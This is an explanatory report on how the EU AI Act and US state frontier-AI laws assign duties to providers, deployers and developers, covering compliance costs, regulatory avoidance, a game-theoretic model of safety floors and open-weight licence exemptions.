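# How legal role definitions shape where AI developers place capabilities and safeguards

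## Which legal roles does AI law create, and what must each one do?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to roles. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is the most detailed of these laws, gives the "provider" of an AI product many duties and its "deployer" fewer. Recent laws in several US states apply almost only to "frontier developers". A company takes on a role through what it does, for example by training a model, selling a product under its own name or using another company's product at work. Companies make most of these choices themselves, so they have some influence over which duties they carry.

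Several companies, together called the value chain, usually stand between a model's training and the person its output affects. Suppose a lab trains a large language model, and a cloud platform hosts it and sells access to it. A software vendor fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case old job applications. The vendor sells the result as a tool that scores candidates. An employer buys the tool and rejects an applicant who gets a low score. If the score was unfair, the fault could lie in the lab's training data, the vendor's fine-tuning or the employer's readiness to trust the score.

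The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) pointed out that the draft assumed one provider would sell a finished system to one user. They described seven arrangements that were already common, some with a single company and some with three or more. The draft also left out general-purpose models, which one company trains and many others build on. The legislators kept the two main roles, renamed the user a deployer, and added separate duties for the companies that supply these models.

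### Providers, deployers and the line between a model and a system

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the roles. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A provider must meet both parts of this definition. If a customer commissions a hiring tool and puts its own name on it, the customer is the provider, not the contractor who built the tool to order and never marketed it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

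"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model or system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This triggers most provider duties, and a company outside Europe can do it from abroad. According to RTR's *Actors*, a guide to the roles from Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, online sales count if the offer targets people in the EU. Signs of this include the site's languages, delivery areas and means of payment. It is not enough that Europeans can open the website. "Putting into service" covers cases without an ordinary sale, where a provider supplies a system directly to a deployer for its first use or starts using a system of its own.

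The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component. A system is something a person or another machine can use, usually a model plus an interface and other software. In the hiring case, the lab supplies a model and the vendor supplies a system that contains it. The Act calls a company in the vendor's position a "downstream provider".

Most of the Act's roles exist only for systems. A company can be the provider of a model, but the Act defines deployers, importers and distributors only in relation to systems. An importer is based in the EU and is the first to bring in a system bearing a non-EU company's name. A distributor passes a system on after that. If the vendor were American and a Dublin reseller introduced its tool to Europe, the reseller would be an importer. The cloud platform, which hosts a model that still carries the lab's name, is neither an importer nor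 a distributor.

A company can hold more than one role. Engler and Renda's simplest arrangement is a warehouse company that writes its own software for assigning tasks to its staff, which makes it both provider and user. Roles can also change hands. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended in July 2026, any company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

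- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, in a way that leaves it high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that uses a general office chatbot to rank job candidates becomes the provider of that system. The chatbot's original supplier then stops being its provider, though it may still have to give the new provider some help.

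### What the lab must do

The lab's duties depend on how powerful its model is, which the Act measures mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetical steps (floating-point operations) used in training. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Because that wording is loose, the European Commission has added a rule of thumb. According to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is only an indication, so a model above it may fall outside the definition if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it may still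 qualify.

The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- keep technical documentation on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties;
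- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

A lab based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of some open-source models escape the two documentation duties.

These duties are all paperwork, and a lab could comply in full without making its model any safer. The duty to deal with a model's dangers applies only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that comes with the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk once training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold of 10^23. The higher threshold also has more legal weight because it is in the Act itself, while the lower one comes from guidelines that the Commission says do not bind the courts.

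A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the upper threshold, or of learning that it will. The lab can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties. If the lab in the hiring case is above the threshold and has no such argument, it must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on against theft and tampering. Labs can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by convincing the Commission that other measures are adequate.

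Even these duties have little to do with the rejected applicant. They concern society-wide harm, and a lab could conscientiously fulfill them all without testing how its model ranks job candidates. The vendor has the duties that cover how candidates are ranked.

### What the vendor and the employer must do

The vendor's tool is a high-risk system. This category covers AI systems intended for uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, as well as certain safety components of products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

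Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the system meets technical requirements for risk management, training data quality, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system. Before the first sale, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements, then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. If the system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct it. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor.

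The vendor cannot do all this alone, because it did not train the underlying model. Article 25 therefore requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies this rule names and made breaches punishable by a fine. Fine-tuning could also make the vendor the provider of a new general-purpose model, but under the Commission's guidelines, only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

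The employer, as deployer, has the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the vendor's instructions for using the tool and assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The employer must monitor the tool's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the tool appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the employer must stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities. It must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants when such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

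Several of these duties depend on what the vendor has written. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system on the basis of them, and carry out the oversight measures the vendor has indicated, so if the instructions contain little detail, these duties require little of the employer. A private employer also doesn't normally have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. That duty falls on public bodies (including a city council that bought the same hiring tool), private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring systems and certain insurance systems.

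The applicant has none of the Act's roles. RTR classes such people as "affected persons", who have no duties under the Act and appear in it mainly as people to inform and protect.

| Role, and who holds it in the hiring case | What triggers it | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model (the lab) | First supplying the model in the EU under its own name; indicative threshold of 10^23 operations | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
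| Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (the lab, if its model is advanced enough) | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system (the vendor) | Supplying a system for a listed use under its own name; or rebranding, substantially modifying or repurposing someone else's system | Technical requirements; quality management; conformity assessment; CE mark; registration; corrective action | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
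| Deployer of a high-risk system (the employer) | Using the system under its own authority for professional purposes | Following instructions; human oversight; monitoring; keeping logs; informing workers and applicants | The same dates as for the provider of the system |
| Importer or distributor (a reseller, if there is one) | Bringing a foreign company's system into the EU, or passing a system on | Checking that the provider has done its part | The same dates as for the provider of the system |

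### What is in force in December 2026

Of the companies in the hiring case, only the lab has most of its duties in force. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission offered cooperation and could not impose fines. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

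High-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them. According to its preamble, this was because neither the technical standards that providers need in order to comply nor the national authorities that will supervise them were ready on time. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay applies to the vendor's duties, the employer's duties, and the rules on when a company takes over the provider role.

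The delay may last longer for the vendor than the dates suggest. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that lawfully selling one unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its hiring tool to a single customer in November 2027 can keep selling it to others without a conformity assessment, as long as it leaves the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

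Until then, a few general rules of the Act apply to the vendor and the employer. Its bans, including one on emotion recognition in the workplace, apply to everyone regardless of role. Both companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendments softened this duty so that no one has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Other law, including data protection law, still applies.

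A company's role also determines who supervises it. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole charge of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. In the hiring case, the Commission therefore supervises the lab, and a national authority supervises the vendor. If the lab or another company in the same group had built the hiring tool on the lab's model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

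### The United States

US states have mostly taken a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

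New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that, from 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

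If the hiring case took place in one of these states, the lab would have duties under the frontier law if its model and revenue were large enough. The vendor, the employer and the cloud platform would have none. Such a law has no equivalent of the deployer and no list of high-risk uses, so it doesn't cover a company that builds on a frontier model without training one, however sensitive the product.

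Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, came closer to the European design. It divided responsibility for high-risk systems between developers and deployers, and counted hiring among the decisions that make a system high-risk. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The developer, here the vendor, had to give its customers documentation on the system's uses, data and known risks. The deployer, here the employer, had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, notify applicants and offer those it rejected a chance to appeal, with some relief for small firms. As written, the act required more of an ordinary private employer than EU law does. But in 2025, before it took effect, legislators reopened the act and moved its start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and the original text is not a reliable guide to Colorado companies'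 current legal duties.

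## Why would a firm prefer one role to another?

Roles with more legal duties cost firms more money. In the hiring case, the vendor has to pay for far more compliance work if its tool is high-risk than if it is ordinary. Fines discourage firms from ignoring these duties. The AI Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, applies to breaches of its outright bans, and lower fines apply to most other breaches. A company that wants to save money without risking a fine has a reason to look for conduct that fits the wording of the law but leaves it with fewer duties.

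A firm that prefers another role can change what it builds. A lab might stop training a model just short of 10^25 operations, or a vendor might drop its candidate score and sell a plain keyword search. A firm can also move a safeguard. The lab might remove its own filter against guessing a candidate's ethnicity and require each vendor, by contract, to install one. Or it can change only the label, as the vendor would if it sold the same scoring tool as a general office assistant.

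These moves affect the applicant differently. A smaller model or simpler tool may be less dangerous. When a firm leaves a safeguard to companies further down the value chain, one that knows the use better may add it, or nobody may. A new label changes who owes a duty but doesn't change the risk.

Some of this is visible on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, where owners describe what they share, and found 1,394 that refer to the Act. Owners claimed to comply or said who was responsible on 1,129 of them, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph, and some passed responsibility to whoever uses the model. Owners stated on nine cards that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One argued that its model was not general-purpose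 because training took less than 10^23 operations, treating the Commission's rule of thumb as part of the Act.

The counts do not separate owners who accept responsibility from owners who pass it on, so they show that relabelling happens but not how often. Such a sentence also has little legal force, because a company that supplies a model under its own name becomes a provider whatever it writes about users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found a product change. The owner of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said in a discussion thread that it had retired them partly to simplify its range and partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements.

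### Avoision and its three tiers

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent, and make economic sense, for example by costing less than compliance would.

The test of intent is the hardest to apply, because the Act has two purposes: to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A lab that publishes a useful model under an open licence, and so avoids some paperwork, may be doing what the legislators hoped for. Yew and colleagues accept this, but they object when a company takes the exemption and contributes little in return, for instance by publishing a model without the safety classifiers that others would need in order to use it.

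Yew and colleagues sort avoision into tiers according to the part of the law it targets. In the most ambitious tier, a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope, where it has no obligations. The Act applies to a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a vendor runs its hiring tool in the United States, where a recruiter uses the scores to draw up a shortlist and sends it to an employer in Dublin. The vendor could argue that only a human decision entered the EU. The argument may well fail, because the Act's preamble extends the law to output intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues cite a precedent. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the definition.

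The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and the wording does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could therefore run product work as research, knowing that some of the resulting data or models will probably end up in products. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

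In the last tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with fewer duties, whether for the type of AI, the level of risk or its role as an operator. Yew and colleagues give the example of a product for schools. If the supplier presents it as a general-purpose model, with education as one use among many, the supplier can serve the same schools with fewer duties than the provider of a high-risk education system would have. The gain is limited because only certain uses in education are high-risk, such as deciding admissions or assessing students. The precedent for operator roles comes from data protection law, which distinguishes the "controller" of personal data from a "processor" that handles it on the controller's behalf. According to Yew and colleagues, Microsoft deflected a duty to inform pupils about their data by arguing that the school was the controller.

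Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act itself, so they rely on precedents, and they warn that courts may still rule out some of these strategies. Their tiers also don't separate strategies that change what a firm builds from those that change only how it labels a product. For example, the shortlist from America requires a new way of working, while the school product needs only new sales material.

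### What the heavier role costs

Whether avoision makes economic sense depends on the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues write that bringing a system or model into line with the Act may cost up to €400,000, and that compliance may add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures come from one 2021 study, and neither applies to a typical company.

The 17% comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the European Commission ordered to support its first draft of the Act. The study calculated how much time companies would spend on five requirements, which concerned training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. A few months later, CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explained the figure's limits in *Clarifying the costs for the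 EU's AI Act* (2021), the note Yew and colleagues cite as their source for the 17%. The figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the researchers took to be about 10% of all AI systems, and only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. A company that routinely tests its systems for accuracy would pay less.

Yew and colleagues cite two sources for the €400,000 figure, neither of which is a cost study. One is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The other is *Voices from the Frontline*, for which Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese (2024) interviewed 21 companies about their view of the coming law. The figure had already appeared in a Center for Data Innovation press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. In it, Mueller put the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000 for a business with a turnover of €10 million, or about 40% of its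 profits. According to CEPS, Mueller had probably added together two of the 2021 study's estimates: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company pays the larger sum once, and only if it has no such system.

The two sides never settled the matter. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended counting the cost of the quality system, while Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including it would be "misleading". The Center belongs to a US think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry, and CEPS was defending its own work. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* also criticised the Commission's analysis. A British government evidence report, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*,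 adds that the 2021 study counted only compliance costs and left out effects such as higher prices or greater consumer trust. Greater trust could offset part of what a company spends.

All these figures predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a rough estimate of what such rules would cost, based on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. Extra evaluations by staff and outsiders, documentation and a quality system would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model. The Future Society had a reason to estimate low because it was arguing for stricter rules, but some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, push the estimate up.

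More recent figures are less complete. TechRound's *Experts Comment* puts a high-risk conformity assessment at six figures and reports a February 2026 survey by ACT Online, in which 58% of developers in the EU and UK said that regulation had delayed a launch. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm a year, but these figures are self-reported and do not isolate the cost of any one role. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a single technical standard takes 6 to 12 months to implement, and about 35 standards are planned for the Act. A figure of €31 billion was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the industry body DIGITALEUROPE published an opinion piece titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). None of these sources estimates the cost of the high-risk duties in their final form.

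The estimates disagree about how high the costs are, but in all of them much of the cost is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company than on a large one. A three-person start-up with a CV-screening tool needs the same kind of quality system as a company with 10,000 staff. On cost alone, small vendors have the strongest reason to avoid the provider role for high-risk systems, while the largest labs have little reason to avoid it for models. The vendors' savings would also come mostly in the future, because their duties have not yet begun.

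### How a weak rule can lower safety

A company can also do less about safety without changing its role at all, if the law puts the duty on its customer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game-theoretic model. It has a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose technology and a "specialist" that adapts it to one field. In the hiring case these would be the lab and the vendor. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the players move in this order:

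1. The regulator announces a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over revenue. The generalist will receive a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The generalist brings safety to a level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises it to the final level β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns rβ₁, and the companies divide the money as agreed.

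The generalist's profit is therefore δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Because costs are quadratic, each additional unit of safety costs a company more than the last. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then both get nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly. With no floor, the specialist earns half a unit for each unit of safety it adds, so it adds safety until the marginal cost reaches half a unit, which happens at 0.25. The generalist does the same, bringing final safety to 0.5. Each company takes in 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

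Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, below the product's existing safety level of 0.5. The generalist knows that the specialist must deliver at least 0.4 whatever it receives. If the generalist does nothing, its revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but its costs disappear, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The specialist then has to supply all the safety itself. It spends 0.16, takes in 0.20 and keeps 0.04, which is still better than walking away. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the floor, doing nothing would have reduced the generalist's profit to 0.125, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25.

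| Rule (even split; r, c₀ and c₁ all 1) | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Floor of 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

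In this example, any floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no floor would. Under a lower floor, the generalist earns more by doing its usual share. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, but the generalist contributes only enough to keep the specialist from leaving. Laufer and colleagues proved more generally that whenever each company gets some of the revenue, some floor for the specialist alone reduces safety. The range of such floors is wider when the generalist takes a larger share. The reduction can be small. In their worked case, where the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, although the generalist's share of the revenue rises from 50% to almost 88%.

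The result assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that penalties are strict enough that everyone complies, and that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone. Each assumption is open to doubt in hiring. The applicant bears the risk, but the customer is the employer, who may pay nothing extra for fairness. A vendor that can reach the lab's model only through an online interface may be unable to fix a fault that came from the model's training, and would then have to press the lab for help or give up the product. Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They found backfiring there too, but those games have the same structure, and the paper contains no data on real companies.

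EU law for the hiring tool resembles a safety floor for the specialist alone, because its technical requirements bind the vendor and not the lab. Whether the floor is weak enough to backfire depends on how safe hiring tools would be without the Act, a level that Laufer and colleagues do not estimate.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

Under a rule from tort law, the law of compensation for harm, the duty should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the lab could remove its model's bias against applicants with career breaks for €500,000, while each of 200 vendors would have to spend €10,000 to correct for it. The duty belongs with the lab, because its fix costs €1.5 million less than the vendors' combined €2 million. If only two vendors used the model for hiring, the duty would belong with them, because their corrections would cost only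 €20,000 in total.

When the rule is applied to AI, the least-cost avoider is often the developer, according to several economic analyses cited in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Operators can do less to prevent harm when a model acts more independently or when the developer knows more about it than they do. That paper is about catastrophes, however, and the argument is weaker for a hiring tool, where the employer can see which applicants it is rejecting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that no company in the chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. If so, a legislator may struggle to tell in advance who the least-cost avoider is.

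There may not be a single least-cost avoider. In the numerical example, the two companies together spend 0.125 to reach a safety level of 0.5, while one company working alone would spend 0.25, because each further gain in safety costs more than the last. Under the floor of 0.4, the specialist therefore spends 0.16 on a product that is less safe than the one the two companies had made for 0.125. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law. Where several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little. On this reading, the least-cost-avoider argument supports a duty for the lab but gives no reason to release the vendor from its own.

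According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law replacing its AI act covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated tools materially influenced. The law divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Under such a rule, a company gains less from being assigned a role with lighter duties, because its share depends on its part in the harm.

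### Reasons to take the heavier role

A company can also lose business by choosing a role with fewer legal duties. A lab that does not want to be the provider of a hiring tool has to let another company sell it under that company's brand. The lab then gives up the direct relationship with the employer, much of its control over how the tool works, and the vendor's share of the revenue.

The model by Laufer and colleagues quantifies part of this. In the example, one company doing both jobs would raise safety to 1 and earn 0.5, while the two companies together earn 0.375 when no floor applies. Separate companies stop improving safety sooner because half the benefit of each improvement goes to the other company. The calculation leaves out the vendor's knowledge of recruitment, which a lab would have to acquire, but it shows how a company could profit from holding both roles even though its duties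 grow. Such a company would also answer to a single supervisor.

Two separate companies can reach the same level of safety if the law binds them both. With floors of 0.5 and 1, each earns 0.25, more than it would without any rule. Neither would invest that much based on a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed. A legal duty makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

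Customers may insist on the heavier duties as well. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected repository cards, and in one of them a dataset's owner warns about a collection of text that has no licence information. The owner argues that such a collection "is unusable without an audit" under the Act's duties for general-purpose models and most large companies' purchasing policies. This is one seller's opinion, but if it is right, suppliers without paperwork lose sales.

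Legislators could also reward developers that accept oversight by a private body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting them from tort claims when users misuse their models. The protection would not cover duties under statutes, such as civil rights or consumer law, so a participating developer would still be liable for discrimination under those laws.

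## Does releasing a model's weights lighten its developer's duties?

The AI Act already gives companies a reason to publish a model's weights, the parameters the model learned in training. A company that does so under a free and open-source licence can skip some of a provider's duties, but the exemption covers only paperwork and doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may still forbid some uses or charge some users. Whether the Act reduces a developer's duties depends on the licence as well as the availability of the weights, so a lab can publish its weights and still have all the duties of a lab that doesn't.

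### What the exemptions waive

The Act has one exemption for open-source systems and another for open-source models. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the whole Act, but Yew and colleagues note that it does not cover systems that are high-risk, banned or subject to the disclosure rules in Article 50, which apply to chatbots and deepfakes, among other things. If the vendor in the hiring case published its tool under an open licence, the tool would still be high-risk and the vendor would keep all its duties. An open-source spam filter would be exempt, but the Act imposes almost no duties for spam filters anyway.

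Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter more, because they cover general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a lab that qualifies can skip three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities;
- giving information to companies that want to build on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the lab is based elsewhere.

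The lab must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights lets others inspect the model but reveals little about its training data or whether the lab respected copyright.

To qualify for the second waiver, the lab has to publish information on the model's architecture and use, including what the model can and cannot do and what a company needs to build it into a product. The waived duty would have required much of the same information, so the vendor mainly loses details about the training data. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the ordinary documentation for vendors covers the type and origin of that data and how the lab curated it. Those details could help a vendor find out why its tool marks down applicants with career breaks.

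The authorities lose more from the exemption. An exempt lab doesn't have to record how it trained and tested the model or what the tests showed. The AI Office can still ask for information, but the lab may have no such record. If the lab is in Hangzhou or San Francisco, the Office may also have no one in Europe to ask.

The European Commission requires providers to publish a summary of their models' training content, even for open-source models, but few did so quickly. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March, nearly eight months after the duty began, that only four providers had published one. All their models were small, open-source or both. The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, for example over copyright and personal data, according to the same project's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of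 Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised labs that had expressly accepted the duty by signing the EU's code of practice but failed to meet it.

The count has since risen. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries but found some of the information in them vague and incomplete. It also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The early figures are too small to prove much, but they do not suggest that labs with open models hid their data more than the large closed labs did.

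### Why models with systemic risk get no relief

An open licence does not lighten a developer's duties for a model with systemic risk. The exemptions are based on the idea that openness provides the transparency that paperwork otherwise would. The heavier duties require a lab to find out whether its model could, for instance, help someone carry out a large cyberattack, and publishing the weights is no substitute for that work. Publication also makes a mistake harder to undo, because the Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

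Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safety measures, which count only towards fulfilling its duties. Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can examine published weights more thoroughly than a closed model and so find faults sooner. That may be true, but it concerns how well a lab can reduce the risk, not whether its model belongs in the category.

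In practice, releasing the weights does lighten one of those duties. The lab has to protect a systemic-risk model against theft, and this matters less once most of what could be stolen is already public.

The exemption is therefore useful mainly to labs whose models fall between the Act's two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Above 10^25, a lab that publishes its weights has the same legal duties as a lab that keeps them, but fewer ways to control how the model is used.

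US frontier AI laws have no comparable exemption. California's SB 53 treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits releasing weights for download. A large frontier developer that releases weights must publish the same framework and report as one that sells access. The framework's security provisions need to cover only unreleased weights, so here too the security duty shrinks on release. New York and Illinois also impose their duties on large developers regardless of how they release their models.

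### Which licences qualify

The Act does not define a free and open-source licence, so the Commission did so in its guidelines.

| Condition | The Commission accepts | The Commission does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reasonable security checks, such as verifying who the user is | Payment, or unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin |
| Use | Proportionate bans on uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights | Research-only or non-commercial terms; an extra licence above a certain number of users; separate commercial licences for particular uses |
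| Modification | Requiring people to share altered versions on the same or similar terms | Payment or other restrictions |
| Distribution | Requiring credit to the author and a copyright notice | A ban on passing on the model or its components |
| No monetisation | Optional paid support; premium versions or extra tools | Free academic use with paid business use; compulsory support contracts; hosting only on a site that charges or shows advertisements |

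A licence that lacks any of the first four rights does not qualify for the exemption. The monetisation rule also applies to labs that charge no money but require people to give personal data to get the model. The Commission treats that data as a form of payment unless the lab uses it strictly for security. A lab that required people to sign up and added their details to a marketing list would lose the exemption.

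The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. The OSI does not accept licences that forbid particular uses. Under the Commission's reading, a lab could forbid the use of its model to design weapons and still qualify.

Meta has released open-weight models on three sets of terms, which give different results. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a separate licence for any company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission lists such limits among its examples of terms that disqualify a licence, so Llama 4's licence does not qualify. Meta also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, but that ban alone might not have disqualified the licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company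 that wants to manage a city's grid with Llama, and the Commission could accept a ban on that use as a safety measure.

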